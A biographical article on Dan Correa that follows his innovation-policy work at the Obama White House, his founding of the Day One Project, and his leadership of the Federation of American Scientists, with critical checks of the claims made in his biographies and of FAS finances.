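# Dan Correa: from White House innovation adviser to head of the Federation of American Scientists

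## Education, first policy work and the Obama White House (to January 2017)

Daniel (Dan) Correa is an American innovation policy specialist who trained as a lawyer and economist. He has led the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) since 2021. Before that, he advised the Obama White House and founded the Day One Project, which turns ideas from scientists and practitioners into proposals government can carry out. Innovation policy covers government efforts to help people discover, develop and use new ideas, such as research funding, prizes, procurement and support for new firms.

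The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is a nonprofit policy organisation. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, founded it in 1945 because they wanted a say in how governments would control the weapon. For decades it was known mainly for its work on nuclear arsenals and government secrecy. *Daniel Correa*, its staff biography, refers to a "proud history advocating for nuclear weapons transparency" and describes Correa's task as widening the work to all of science policymaking. His background was in economics, broadband and entrepreneurship.

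His government service was at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Congress created it in 1976. *Exit Memo* (2017), by Holdren and Smith, OSTP's last leaders under Obama, described a broad mandate to advise the president on the scientific side of any issue, ensure that agencies base their policies on sound science, and see that federal research money does as much good as possible. The agencies hold most of that money, though. The Congressional Research Service's *The President's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2014) reported that some experts thought the council that coordinates the agencies' science had too little authority over them, and that some scientists wanted the OSTP director to have more say over budgets. An OSTP adviser works largely by persuasion, so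 a biography that credits one with "investing" federal funds may mean that the adviser persuaded agencies to spend them.

### Education and early policy work

Correa earned a bachelor's degree at Dartmouth College, then a master's in economics and a law degree at Yale. He was also a Kauffman Fellow in Law, Economics and Entrepreneurship at Yale Law School. His biographies are consistent on these details but don't give dates for any of them.

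He came to policy through the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. FAS describes him as ITIF's first employee and says he led the development of its technology, entrepreneurship and innovation policy. ITIF's *Dan Correa*, a biography from his White House years, describes him as an analyst who wrote reports. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the first hire at a small organisation may well do senior work under a junior title.

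The four publications ITIF lists for Correa date from February 2007 to May 2008. One used 26 indicators to measure how far each of the 50 state economies had moved towards the "New Economy". The other three are about broadband and build on one another. The first ranked the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, on broadband adoption, speed and price. An article in *IEEE Internet Computing* then documented that other nations had more robust broadband than the United States. The last, *Explaining International Broadband Leadership*, drew on those countries' experience to make 11 policy recommendations. These called for government to work on both supply, by getting faster networks to more places, and demand, by getting consumers to sign up. According to ITIF, *The Atlantic*, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* all cited his reports.

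Correa's clients also included the Connecticut Technology Council, which he advised on state entrepreneurship policy, and the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre that does analysis for OSTP. He also worked on several political campaigns.

### Dates and titles at OSTP

Correa joined the White House between February and late July 2014, judging by two documents from that year. The attendee list for the National Academies' two-day February meeting, *Novel Financing for Innovation* (2014), lists him as an adjunct research associate at the Science and Technology Policy Institute. *Strategy for American Innovation* (2014), a Federal Register notice of 29 July from the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National Economic Council, lists him as the contact for questions, with an OSTP telephone number.

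He got there through FUSE, a nonprofit that places experienced professionals in one-year government posts, usually in cities and counties. FUSE's *Dan Correa* dates the fellowship to 2014-15. The fellowship was his first job in government, and he told FUSE in December 2021 that he felt like he "had won the lottery" with the team he joined.

Correa stayed on after his fellowship year ended. He signed a White House blog post in August 2015 as Senior Advisor for Innovation Policy, and his slides from June 2016 carry the same title. GCN (2016), a trade publication on government technology, used nearly the same title in its report on a talk he gave on 2 November 2016, eleven weeks before Obama left office.

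Later biographies differ on both his title and his length of service. Stanford FSI's *Daniel Correa*, from the institute where he next led a project, gives his title as Assistant Director for Innovation Policy and his service as "nearly four years". FAS gives four years, as does *Dan Correa* from the Institute for Progress, a think tank on whose board he sits. But the period from the end of February 2014 to 20 January 2017 is just under three years. The longer figures might include his earlier consulting for the institute that serves OSTP, though neither FAS nor Stanford explains them that way. FUSE also uses the Assistant Director title, which could reflect a promotion in the last weeks of the administration or a second title for the same job.

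### Tom Kalil and the call to action

The senior figure in OSTP's innovation work was Tom Kalil, whom the National Academies listed at the same February meeting as Deputy Director for Technology and Innovation. Kalil had worked on technology policy for President Clinton as well, and had spent 14 years in the White House by July 2015, according to Getting Smart's *Driving Innovation from the White House* (2015). (Getting Smart also has him running OSTP. John Holdren did that.)

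A November 2016 White House post on entrepreneurship by Kalil and his colleague Doug Rand illustrates the method. White House staff collect steps that agencies can take with their existing powers and money. They also issue a public "call to action", to which companies, universities and investors respond with their own commitments, and then announce everything together. In this case the commitments came from 79 companies, more than 30 groups of angel investors and the engineering deans of more than 200 universities. A small office can prompt action by many organizations this way at little expense, but the weakness is that the announcement counts commitments that no one has yet fulfilled.

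Correa probably reported to Kalil, but this is an inference, and his exact position is unclear. The closest link between them dates from July 2014, when Miller and Kalil invited the public, in *Crowdsourcing Ideas to Accelerate Economic Growth and Prosperity*, to send in proposals for a new innovation strategy. Correa was the contact for the formal notice. FUSE's *Helping to Advance the Administration's Innovation Initiatives* says he worked closely with "senior officials", agencies, industry and philanthropists, but names none of them. In the 2021 interview, Correa credited the White House team as a whole, saying that it had "forged a set of approaches for high-impact service" and that its members still held retreats together.

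### The 2015 Strategy for American Innovation

The *Strategy for American Innovation* set out the administration's overall plans for innovation and the reasons for them. Obama released it in September 2009 and updated it in February 2011. Work on a third version began with the July 2014 notice. OSTP and the National Economic Council, the president's economic policy staff, shared responsibility for that version.

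The two offices put 25 questions to the public and told respondents that "specific, actionable proposals" would be more useful than general observations. A good answer would identify a problem, who should run the solution and what steps the administration might take, with likely costs, benefits and evidence. Day One Project memos have a similar format, but it is unclear whether Correa drafted these instructions, and the two offices' chiefs of staff signed the notice. One question asked what "institutional innovation" the country needed, citing patents, the agricultural extension service and peer review as past examples. ITIF, Correa's former employer, was among the respondents, and Ezell (2014) submitted its *Comments to White House on Strategy for American Innovation RFI* on the closing date.

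The finished document, the National Economic Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy's *A Strategy for American Innovation* (2015), came out on 21 October 2015 and runs to about 120 pages. It has six parts. Three concern the ingredients of innovation:

- public investment in research, education and infrastructure
- conditions for private firms, including a permanent tax credit for research
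- ways for ordinary people to take part, such as prizes and citizen science

The other three deal with jobs and growth, national priorities such as precision medicine and clean energy, and making government more innovative. The 2011 version had only three parts, and the section on government is the most obvious addition. It proposed a network of innovation labs in federal agencies and a "toolkit" of methods that included paying for outcomes instead of inputs. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *米国イノベーション戦略 2015年概要* (2015) describes the new edition as keeping the earlier content and adding to it.

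The Strategy contained little new money. ExecutiveGov linked it to more than $300 million for brain research and more than $30 million for smart cities in the 2016 budget, and CompTIA's *Obama Administration Releases the "Strategy for American Innovation"* highlighted $215 million for precision medicine. But the brain programme dated from 2013 and the precision medicine programme from January 2015, and the $215 million was a request to Congress. Strategies of this kind bring programmes and budget requests together under a common rationale.

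Results are hard to attribute for the same reason. The Strategy set a goal of 45 manufacturing institutes within ten years, with ten already funded. By January 2017, Holdren and Smith reported that the network had over $600 million in federal money, more than $1.3 billion from other sources, and more institutes on the way. Kalil and Rand counted a research tax credit open to startups without revenue among Obama's achievements. Immigration reform, which the Strategy called for, did not pass Congress. The best case that such a document made a difference is the use of incentive prizes, which began before Correa arrived. The 2009 edition identified prizes as a tool for agencies, Congress gave agencies the authority to offer them in 2010, and by the end of the administration they had run over 700 competitions.

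Biographies of Correa differ on his role in the Strategy. According to ITIF's biography, written while he was in the job, he co-led "a 2015 update". Later biographies from Stanford and FAS say he "developed" the administration's innovation strategy, omitting that he had a co-lead and that the strategy was nearly five years old when he joined. ITIF's wording fits the other evidence better, since the notice shows him handling the public consultation. But ITIF's biography was probably based on information he supplied, and the Strategy's title page credits the two offices and no individuals.

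### The Smart Cities Initiative

According to the same ITIF biography, Correa led the White House Smart Cities Initiative, and there is more evidence for this claim. He announced the launch event in the White House's *Creating Smarter Cities through Science, Technology and Civic Participation* (2015) and presented the programme in *White House Smart Cities Initiative* (Correa, 2016). A smart city, in this usage, gathers data from cheap sensors and other sources to run services better. In his August 2015 post, Correa closely followed Kalil's method by inviting readers to submit "potential commitments" through a web form by 1 September.

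The White House launched its Smart Cities Initiative on 14 September 2015. *Smart cities think big with $160 million White House program* (Morris, 2015) reported the total, which the White House fact sheet, *Administration Announces New "Smart Cities" Initiative to Help Communities Tackle Local Challenges*, divided into about $105 million of new grants and spending and about $55 million that was only proposed. The word "new" is also imprecise, because several agencies were announcing multi-year plans or the next round of existing programs.

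| Agency | Sum announced | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | Over $35 million in grants, plus $7.5 million proposed | Research on networks, sensors and infrastructure, including 500 sensor nodes in Chicago |
| Homeland Security | $50 million over five years | Emergency-response technology, through its First Responder programme |
| Transportation | Over $40 million | Connected-vehicle pilots, chiefly in Manhattan and Tampa |
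| Energy | Almost $10 million | Transport modelling, smart buildings and a power-grid competition |
| Economic Development Administration | $10 million | Another round of its regional innovation grants |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | $5 million planned | Trials and standards for connected devices |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Up to $4.5 million | Air-quality studies with low-cost sensors |

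Outside government, more than 20 partnerships between cities and universities formed the MetroLab Network with a $1 million foundation grant and promised over 60 projects within a year.

Correa argued that cities had only recently begun to act as "laboratories of innovation" on traffic, crime and homelessness, GCN reported in November 2016. He liked the Transportation Department's Smart City Challenge, a contest for a large grant, because every community that entered, not just the winner, came away with a plan. He also saw pilots as a way to work out security and privacy with the public. He wanted more agencies to copy Hack the Pentagon, in which the Defense Department had invited hackers to look for flaws in its public websites.

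The totals grew quickly and are hard to reconcile. Benton's *Announcing Over $80 million in New Federal Investment* recorded that the White House added over $80 million in September 2016 and raised the number of communities to more than 70. Brasuell (2016), in *White House Announces New Wave of 'Smart Cities Initiative' Funding*, put the running total at $240 million. Five weeks later Correa cited "over $350 million", and in January Holdren and Smith gave "nearly $350 million". The Transportation Department's challenge, which gave $40 million to Columbus, Ohio, might account for some of the gap, although the White House had described it as separate from the initiative. Including it would still leave about $70 million unexplained.

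All of these figures measure inputs. The only recurring performance figure, a cut of 25 percent or more in travel times, comes from a traffic-signal pilot in Pittsburgh that Correa cited in August 2015, before the initiative existed. Two months later, the Strategy gave the same 25 percent as an example of what the initiative would achieve. Holdren and Smith reported dollars and participating communities in their closing account, but did not say whether traffic, crime or air quality had changed.

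Both FAS and Stanford now credit Correa with leading initiatives that invested "hundreds of millions of dollars". The smart cities initiative alone would barely justify that phrase based on its later totals, and would not based on the $160 million at its launch. The money belonged to at least seven agencies, and some of it would have been spent under existing programmes even if the White House had not given it a common name. Correa probably got those agencies and their outside partners to announce it together, and kept more of them joining. He was thinking about how to make that last by June 2016, seven months before the administration ended, when the closing slide of his presentation listed "Institutionalization" as a topic for discussion.

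## From the White House to the Day One Project and the top post at FAS (2017 to 2021)

Correa held three posts between leaving the White House in January 2017 and joining FAS in 2019. Their dates are hard to establish, and only two of the posts left a visible record.

### Between government and FAS

Correa was a strategic adviser to the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that tries to improve how the federal government works. According to FAS, he established the Partnership's Federal Innovation Council in 2017. The Partnership's *Federal Innovation Council* dates the council's meetings from 2018 to 2024. Both could be right if he planned it in 2017 and its members first met the next year. Federal News Network's *Federal innovators now have a new 'support group' style council* quoted him on the shortage of venues for discussing innovation in government. Josh Marcuse, the council's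 co-chairman, also wanted it to keep programmes going when the White House changed hands, a problem Correa had raised on his closing slide in June 2016.

The members were career officials who met monthly. The Partnership for Public Service lists a seven-point innovation agenda among the council's publications, along with shorter pieces on procurement, data and customer service. One piece proposed applying the high-risk research methods of science and medicine to social and economic problems. The Partnership doesn't credit Correa with any of this work, and some of it probably came out after he left.

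He led the Technology and Public Policy Project at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. The project worked with the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Governance* describes the project's aim as "implementation-ready proposals" for the winner of the 2020 presidential election. The project helped organise a briefing for Congress on technological competition with China. Anthony Vinci, who spoke at the briefing, also wrote a working paper proposing joint ventures in which government would share some of its data with companies, under safeguards, to speed up national security technology. A companion paper by Amy Webb, apparently from the same project, called for a central federal office for long-range science and technology planning.

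Correa also had an advisory role at the Center for American Entrepreneurship, which describes itself as a nonpartisan research and advocacy group, founded in July 2017, that makes the case for startups to policymakers (Center for American Entrepreneurship, 2026). No published work by Correa from that role has been found.

### Starting the Day One Project

Correa joined FAS in 2019 to launch the Day One Project, whose premise was very close to that of the Stanford project. In *Renewing the Call for Bold Policy Ideas*, which FAS published in March 2024, he recalled the original pitch as 100 actionable science and technology ideas for the winner of the 2020 election, ready for the first day in office. The project began before anyone knew who would win, so it looked for ideas that both parties could support. A new administration has many posts to fill and little time to work out proposals, so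 a finished plan has a better chance at the start than two years later.

The public launch took place in January 2020. InfluenceWatch's *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)*, a profile from a conservative watchdog site, gives the date as 23 January and says that more than 20 groups helped to fund the project. The Federation of American Scientists' *About the Day One Project*, from about the summer of 2021, names eight partners:

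- Craig Newmark Philanthropies
- the Kavli Foundation
- Schmidt Futures
- the Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation
- the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation
- the Lemelson Foundation
- the Chan Zuckerberg philanthropy
- the Ford Foundation

How much each of them gave is unclear. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, was closely connected to Correa's earlier career. Tom Kalil had become its chief innovation officer, and InfluenceWatch reports that he and his colleague Kumar Garg spoke at the launch.

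InfluenceWatch criticizes this relationship. It describes Day One as a project for filling government science posts and says that Schmidt Futures, which cannot legally pay for federal positions, gave money to FAS, which can. FAS's own description emphasizes ideas, but FAS also worked on staffing. It asked former officials which technical roles agencies would need to fill, and it employed a "talent fellow". InfluenceWatch is therefore right that placing people was part of the work, but it omits the policy memos, which were the larger public product.

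### How an idea became a memo

The consultancy Luminary Labs, whose chief executive attended the launch, describes the first round in *Today's policy, tomorrow's reality* (2020). Anyone could submit an idea through a short online form by explaining what the problem was, why it mattered and what to do about it. The project posted 15 ideas as examples and set a deadline of 6 February. It would then choose a group for a 45-day "sprint", in which experienced policy people would help participants turn their ideas into proposals. Later in the year, participants would have a chance to pitch their proposals to policymakers.

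Meanwhile the staff consulted people who had already done these jobs. By FAS's count, more than 250 veteran policymakers attended its workshops over about a year. The workshops covered almost every major federal agency with a large science role, and they were off the record so that participants could be candid about what had gone wrong. The project also had two technical editors.

The finished product was a policy memo, a short proposal that sets out a problem, the government body that should act, and the steps it should take. In *Creating an Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA-L) for the Department of Labor*, Schoop, Prabhakar and colleagues (2021) asked Congress and the Biden administration for $100 million a year for five years to fund an agency that would look for ways to help workers, modeled on DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. Arati Prabhakar had run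 DARPA, and two of her three co-authors, Joshua Schoop and Andrew Sosanya, worked for Day One. The memo carries a disclaimer that its views belong to the authors and not to the project, so it is hard to treat any single memo as Correa's position, or even FAS's.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Publication Archive* shows memos from the week of Biden's inauguration on disaster resilience, teacher recruitment and the State Department's handling of science. Two months later Steven Aftergood, who ran the FAS project on government secrecy, reported that Day One had sent the new administration proposals answering questions that Biden had put to his science adviser, Eric Lander, in a letter of 15 January. One question was about the lessons of the pandemic, and Day One recommended a health research agency modelled on DARPA.

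The sprints continued as "accelerators" on particular themes. One on technology policy began in March 2021 and produced 18 proposals from more than 30 authors. It ended with a showcase where the Commerce Department's acting general counsel spoke. The proposals presented there included accessibility standards for self-driving vehicles and a plan for training quantum technology workers.

Correa has argued that the format matters less than the authors' persistence. FAS calls this policy entrepreneurship, which means developing a specific policy idea and then working to get it adopted. Authors were supposed to keep talking to officials after publication, which is a lot to ask of working scientists and probably favours people who already know Washington.

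### How many memos, and what government adopted

By March 2024, according to Correa, FAS had run 18 accelerators with 183 participants, who produced 132 memos and recommendations on top of the first batch. He doesn't say whether that batch reached its target of 100, but if it did, the total was about 230. Erik (2024) wrote on the EntreWorks blog that November that the site had "hundreds of policy memos", which is consistent with that total.

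Adoption is harder to establish. Correa named four memos in the 2024 article as having led to, or contributed to, later action:

- Mike Stebbins and Geoff Ling made the case for ARPA-H, the health research agency, which now exists and had received more than $2.5 billion.
- Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed focused research organisations. Correa says the memo led to a network of philanthropic projects and inspired several federal ones.
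- Lauren Shum wrote about lead in aviation fuel. He credits this memo with laying part of the groundwork for an Environmental Protection Agency finding of October 2023 that the pollution endangers the public.
- Mark Lemley and Orly Lobel proposed ways to ban non-compete agreements, which stop employees from moving to rival firms. He called this one "partially implemented".

The Day One Project's website claims more broadly that the project and its contributors "inspired" over $2.6 billion in federal investment, eight federal initiatives and four executive actions. The total almost certainly includes ARPA-H's funding, which would account for nearly all of it. The financial record of the whole programme would then depend on how much credit one memo deserves for the agency.

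All of this is FAS's own account. ARPA-H and the finding on aviation lead are real government actions, but no known official document credits a Day One memo with either of them, or with the changes on non-competes. Aftergood's report gives the ARPA-H claim some support, because it shows that Day One sent the idea to the White House when the president had asked for proposals, but it doesn't show that anyone there acted because of it. Correa is more careful than the website, at least on aviation lead, where he claims only part of the credit. He doesn't say how many memos had no effect, so a success rate can't be calculated.

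### Focused research organisations

The memo on focused research organisations is the easiest to follow from proposal to result, because the idea has a distinctive name and Rodriques and Marblestone, who wrote the memo, went on to carry it out. They published *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* on 24 September 2020, six weeks before the election.

A focused research organisation (FRO) is an independent, time-limited nonprofit team that builds a research tool or dataset that neither universities nor companies are likely to build. Rodriques and Marblestone attributed this to incentives. Universities reward individual credit, which discourages scientists from spending years on a team engineering project. Companies are good at teamwork but have little reason to make something that everyone can use for free. Developing a cheaper way to map the brain's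 wiring, for example, needs a coordinated team and might benefit a whole field without ever making a profit.

They asked the next administration to set up 16 FROs, four a year for four years, for about $1 billion. Each would get $25 million to $75 million over five to seven years, roughly ten times what a typical academic grant provides. OSTP would oversee the programme. Each organisation would be run by a chief executive with full-time staff, as in a startup, and would normally close at the end of its term so that it didn't drift from its purpose. They also suggested that a single programme manager might choose the projects instead of a committee of peer reviewers, since committees tend to avoid ideas on which experts disagree.

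The idea was older than Day One. According to MIT's account, it grew out of the difficulty that Marblestone, Rodriques and others had in starting large brain-mapping projects, and they met Kalil while he was still at the White House. Correa's part was to publish and promote the proposal. He writes in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026) that he "helped champion" the concept, which seems fair.

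The federal government didn't take it up at the time. Correa writes that he saw at first hand that federal research agencies "weren't ready for the experiment" until philanthropy had answered some basic questions about it. This may well be true, but he wrote it in an essay supporting X-Labs, the National Science Foundation's 2026 programme for independent research teams, and it helps his case to say that philanthropy tests a model before government expands it. According to the memo, setting up anything like an FRO also required approval from Congress, which was an onerous process. An agency could therefore have liked the idea and still had no quick way to pay for it.

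In 2021, Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that starts and supports FROs. Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025) report in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* that FROs usually have 10 to 30 full-time staff, cost $20 million to $50 million and run for three to seven years, so actual FROs are somewhat cheaper than those in the memo. Correa says ten have launched, the same number Marblestone gave in December 2025, when Correa interviewed him and Rodriques for the FAS article *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*. The field notes, published that autumn, list nine by name. More than 30 philanthropic organisations and several government bodies have funded FROs.

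Some of these teams have produced data, methods and software that other researchers can use. One released the largest public dataset on how approved drugs interact with human receptor proteins. Another made it possible to run more than 27 times as many samples through a protein analysis at once, and its long-term goal is to make single-cell work 100 times cheaper. A third develops Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Google DeepMind's AI programs used Lean to reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

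Convergent has also moved away from the memo on milestones and peer review. Rodriques and Marblestone wanted quantitative targets and end points fixed in advance. Marblestone and colleagues now report that rigid milestones worked badly, because nobody could forecast the right ones years ahead, and that teams do better with a fixed overall aim and near-term goals that they revise several times a year. Marblestone told Correa that peer reviewers had examined all of Convergent's FROs and given valuable input. A trial is supposed to settle such questions, so these findings give some support to Correa's view that a philanthropic stage was worthwhile, whatever the reason for it. Rodriques still described the model in that interview as early and experimental. Convergent Research's *A mission control for frontier technology* carries a November 2026 notice that Marblestone would step down as chief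 executive on 1 December and become an adviser.

### Appointment as chief executive

Biden's victory gave Day One an administration to advise. FAS president Ali Nouri left to join the new administration's Energy Department in January 2021, according to the department's *Statement by Secretary Granholm on the Senate's Confirmation of Dr. Ali Nouri*. Correa became acting president that month while continuing to direct Day One.

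The board made him chief executive later in 2021, but the month is uncertain. *FAS Announces Selection of Daniel Correa to Serve as Chief Executive Officer* is undated and says only that he had been acting president "since January". The Day One page from about the summer of 2021 still lists him as acting president, so the appointment most likely came in the second half of the year, unless FAS was slow to update the page.

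Gilman Louie and Rosina Bierbaum, the board's chair and vice chair, made the case for him by citing his work with Day One over the previous two years. Aftergood welcomed the choice and said the organisation had always been an "idea factory".

Correa named three priorities in the announcement: biological and public health threats, a technical workforce able to compete in the modern economy, and climate change. He presented them as additions to the work the Manhattan Project scientists had begun. Neither he nor anyone else quoted in the announcement mentioned artificial intelligence.

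Schoop, the deputy director since 2019, took over Day One. In the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Welcomes Expanded Leadership in Science, Technology, Education, & Talent*, Correa called him "the person who has been most responsible for so much of its impact". Such announcements are usually generous, but the remark is still a reason not to credit Correa alone with what the project achieved. The announcement also introduced a director of science policy, Erica Goldman, and the organisation's first director of education, workforce and talent, Sara Schapiro, whose post matched one of the three priorities.

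## Running FAS and arguing for changes in how science is funded (2021 to 2026)

FAS spent $2.9 million in the year to June 2020 and $27.2 million in the year to June 2024. Most of the growth came after Correa took charge as acting president in January 2021. The figures below are from the tax filings in ProPublica's *Federation Of American Scientists*.

| Year to June | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
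|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $6.8 million | $2.9 million | $9.1 million |
| 2021 | $3.6 million | $4.9 million | $7.9 million |
| 2022 | $28.9 million | $8.4 million | $28.3 million |
| 2023 | $11.5 million | $18.3 million | $21.5 million |
| 2024 | $29.4 million | $27.2 million | $31.7 million |

Expenses are a better guide to FAS's size than revenue, because American nonprofits often record all of a multiyear grant as revenue when the donor promises it. This probably explains the large surplus in 2022 and the deficit in 2023.

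Spending on salaries below executive level rose about tenfold over the four years, from $1.0 million to $10.1 million. The number of employees is less certain. Intellispect's *Federation of American Scientists* gives 36 as of June 2022, and GoFractional's *Federation of American Scientists* gives about 108 in the United States in August 2026, an estimate FAS hasn't confirmed. Some of the best-paid people in the filings are fellows, so the payroll may overstate the size of the core staff.

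Correa's pay was $529,209 in the 2024 filing, plus $81,081 in other compensation, and $581,221 in the previous year's filing. The 2020 filing lists $148,750 for his predecessor, Ali Nouri. Correa's 2024 pay was about three and a half times Nouri's, at an organisation that spent more than nine times as much.

FAS's audit for the year to June 2024 found a material weakness, a flaw in its financial controls that could stop it from tracking and reporting its finances reliably. FAS also submitted a required federal form late, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 358091*. The next year's audit of its federal grants had no findings. FAS spent $7.19 million in federal money that year, $7.05 million of it from one Agriculture Department programme for regional food business centres, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 395843* (2026).

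### New programmes, and what became of the old ones

In March 2022, Correa described the agenda he wanted for FAS in Luminary Labs' *Science, infrastructure, and American innovation*. FAS would keep its expertise on nuclear weapons and add climate, access to opportunity, high-skilled immigration and economic competitiveness. He thought immigration was probably the most important of these for science and technology. He also complained that the Education Department had a tiny budget for ambitious research.

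In the year to June 2024, nuclear weapons were one of FAS's seven priority areas, alongside subjects such as energy, environmental justice and entrepreneurship, according to Charity Navigator's *Federation of American Scientists*. Its first goal for the year was to deliver the work it had "contracted for" on time and within budget. FAS had become partly a service organisation, and had already helped support the 60 finalists in a federal competition for regional development grants.

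FAS continued to expand in 2025, when it hired its first chief science officer, Jedidah Isler, and acquired the MetroLab Network, as Correa reported in the *2025 annual report*. MetroLab began when Correa's Smart Cities Initiative launched. In February 2026 FAS opened a centre to rethink how government regulates, with climate policy as a main concern, according to FAS's *FAS Launches New "Center for Regulatory Ingenuity" to Modernize American Governance* (2026).

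FAS has kept up its nuclear work, and its staff still write the Nuclear Notebook, a long-running series of estimates of the world's arsenals. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 100 American tactical bombs are at bases in Europe. The team also contributed to a Swedish peace research institute's annual survey, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SIPRI Yearbook 2025* (2025). Carnegie Corporation's *Federation of American Scientists* (2025) records a recent two-year grant to study whether new technologies could find mobile nuclear launchers that depend on stealth. But nuclear weapons, once close to FAS's whole identity, are now a specialism there, and the Notebook has four authors in an organisation of perhaps a hundred people.

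FAS's work on government secrecy ended in Correa's first year. Steven Aftergood had directed it since 1991, and his lawsuit against the Central Intelligence Agency led the government to publish its total intelligence budget in 1997 for the first time in fifty years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Steven Aftergood*. He also wrote *Secrecy News* from 2000 to 2021. FreeGovInfo's *Aftergood discontinues SecrecyNews* (2022) reported that he had ended the programme and was "in transition", not retired. Why it ended is unclear. It may have been hard to continue without Aftergood because it relied so heavily on him, though a growing organisation could presumably have hired a successor.

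America's Data Index, which tracks changes in federal datasets, is the closest thing FAS now does to Aftergood's work. He sought information that the government had never released, while the index covers information that the government already publishes and might withdraw. The Packard Foundation's *Federation of American Scientists* lists $250,000 for the index across 2025 and 2026.

### Scientists in politics, and reform of the system

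Correa justifies the wider agenda by appealing to the founders of FAS. In 2023, while the film *Oppenheimer* was in cinemas, he wrote *Oppenheimer Reminds Scientists to Speak Up for a Better World* for Scientific American. He argued that scientists have a duty to take part in politics and that silence has consequences. He cited a poll in which more than 90 percent of scientists considered political activism a responsibility at least some of the time. He specifically wanted scientists to work out solutions with lawmakers, as people who write FAS memos do.

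His best example is lead. Scientists and local campaigners established the danger, and 9.2 million lead pipes remain in the United States, so the evidence points fairly directly to a policy. The pandemic disputes over vaccines and shutdowns, which he mentions only in passing, are harder. People who agreed on the epidemiology could still disagree about closing schools, and he says little about how a scientist should act in that situation. His historical examples are also less encouraging than he suggests. The atomic scientists' petition to President Truman didn't prevent the bombing of Hiroshima, and Oppenheimer lost his security clearance.

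Correa also made an economic case. The Federation of American Scientists lists *Agenda for an American Renewal*, a policy memo from May 2025, among his publications. Its summary calls for investing in research to create "industries of the future", bringing capital and expertise back to the United States, and working with allies while protecting technologies that matter for security. In the 2022 interview, Correa had listed competitiveness too, but he had also wanted equity and inclusion to be a central priority of every Day One proposal. The memo's summary, written four months into President Trump's second term, leads with industry and security.

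By the end of 2025 Correa was telling supporters that hoping for a return to the status quo would not work. He and Christofer Nelson, who heads an association of science museums, developed this argument in June 2026 in the Federation of American Scientists' *Science and Technology Must Deliver for the Public*. They wrote that trust in individual scientists remains fairly high, but that the public increasingly distrusts scientific institutions and doubts that research spending brings tangible benefits. Although both men lead organisations that promote science, they called this erosion of trust "understandable".

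They want administrative changes: more transparent indirect costs (the share of a grant that pays for buildings and administration), more proportionate research security rules and a review process that gives more weight to public benefit. They also want local people to help set priorities, and have begun collecting ideas in states including Colorado. But they criticised a rule proposed by the White House Office of Management and Budget as an example of change that weakens research in the name of efficiency.

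Their claim that grantees now often spend more time on compliance than on their actual work looks too strong. They gave no figure for it. A common estimate, which the original X-Labs proposal also uses, is that scientists report spending nearly half their time on grant paperwork, and that seems to include applying for money. The burden is clearly heavy, but this estimate doesn't show that it takes more time than the research.

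### Three ways for government to experiment

Correa gives his most developed account of reform in *Experimenting with Science and Structure in Government* (Correa, 2026), a conversation published in August 2026. He spoke with Seemay Chou, co-founder of the research company Arcadia Science, and Loren DeJonge Schulman, who directs FAS's work on government capacity.

Chou described an experiment at her own company, Arcadia, which doesn't let its scientists publish in journals and lists contributors alphabetically instead of by rank. Her scientists told her that dropping the ranking changed their work more than anything else, because they no longer had to protect their place on a paper. This is one founder's impression of her own company, and she acknowledged that the rule also filters for people willing to work that way. She didn't think government should be the first to try such things.

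Correa then sorted government experiments into three kinds. In one, government adopts what others have tested instead of experimenting itself. For example, philanthropists paid for the first focused research organisations (FROs), and government is now adding the model at what he called "a modest size". In an older example he gave, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute funded people instead of projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later did some of the same.

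Another kind is a unit that studies how to fund science, such as the National Science Foundation's (NSF) unit for metascience, or research on how science works. Correa said "we actually don't know enough" about which methods produce breakthroughs. A February 2022 memo that FAS lists among his publications proposed that NSF pilot and evaluate grants by lottery. Choosing proposals by chance makes it easier to compare funded and unfunded ones fairly.

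His remaining category is giving talented people the freedom to shape a field by finding and working on its bottlenecks. He said research agencies aren't organised like this, and that organising them this way would take a very different approach to hiring and authority.

These ideas are in tension, because adopting tested models makes government a cautious follower, while empowering field leaders requires it to back untested judgments. DeJonge Schulman had just asked which role government should play, and Correa's scheme includes both. Her own answer to whether federal institutions could experiment like this was "maybe". Much of their money is committed in advance, and the rest comes with a growing number of conditions. Experiments also often end when the leader who started them leaves, which is especially a problem for any plan that depends on exceptional individuals.

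Correa saw a practical opportunity in NSF's reauthorisation by Congress, due in 2027. He pointed out that NSF lacks a friendly outside group to supply ideas and check results, as Unlock Aid did for the US foreign aid agency. It also has no partner foundation like the Energy Department's.

### X-Labs

X-Labs is the largest test so far of the idea that government should adopt models philanthropy has tried. Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, set out the original plan in rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*. He proposed at least 20 independent labs, each receiving $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, with no more than 70 percent winning a second term. NSF, NIH and the Energy Department would pay for them by reallocating about one percent of their combined science budgets. Some labs would do open-ended basic science, while others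 would build tools, as FROs do. Further awards would go to organisations that pass money on to others and to teams still planning a lab.

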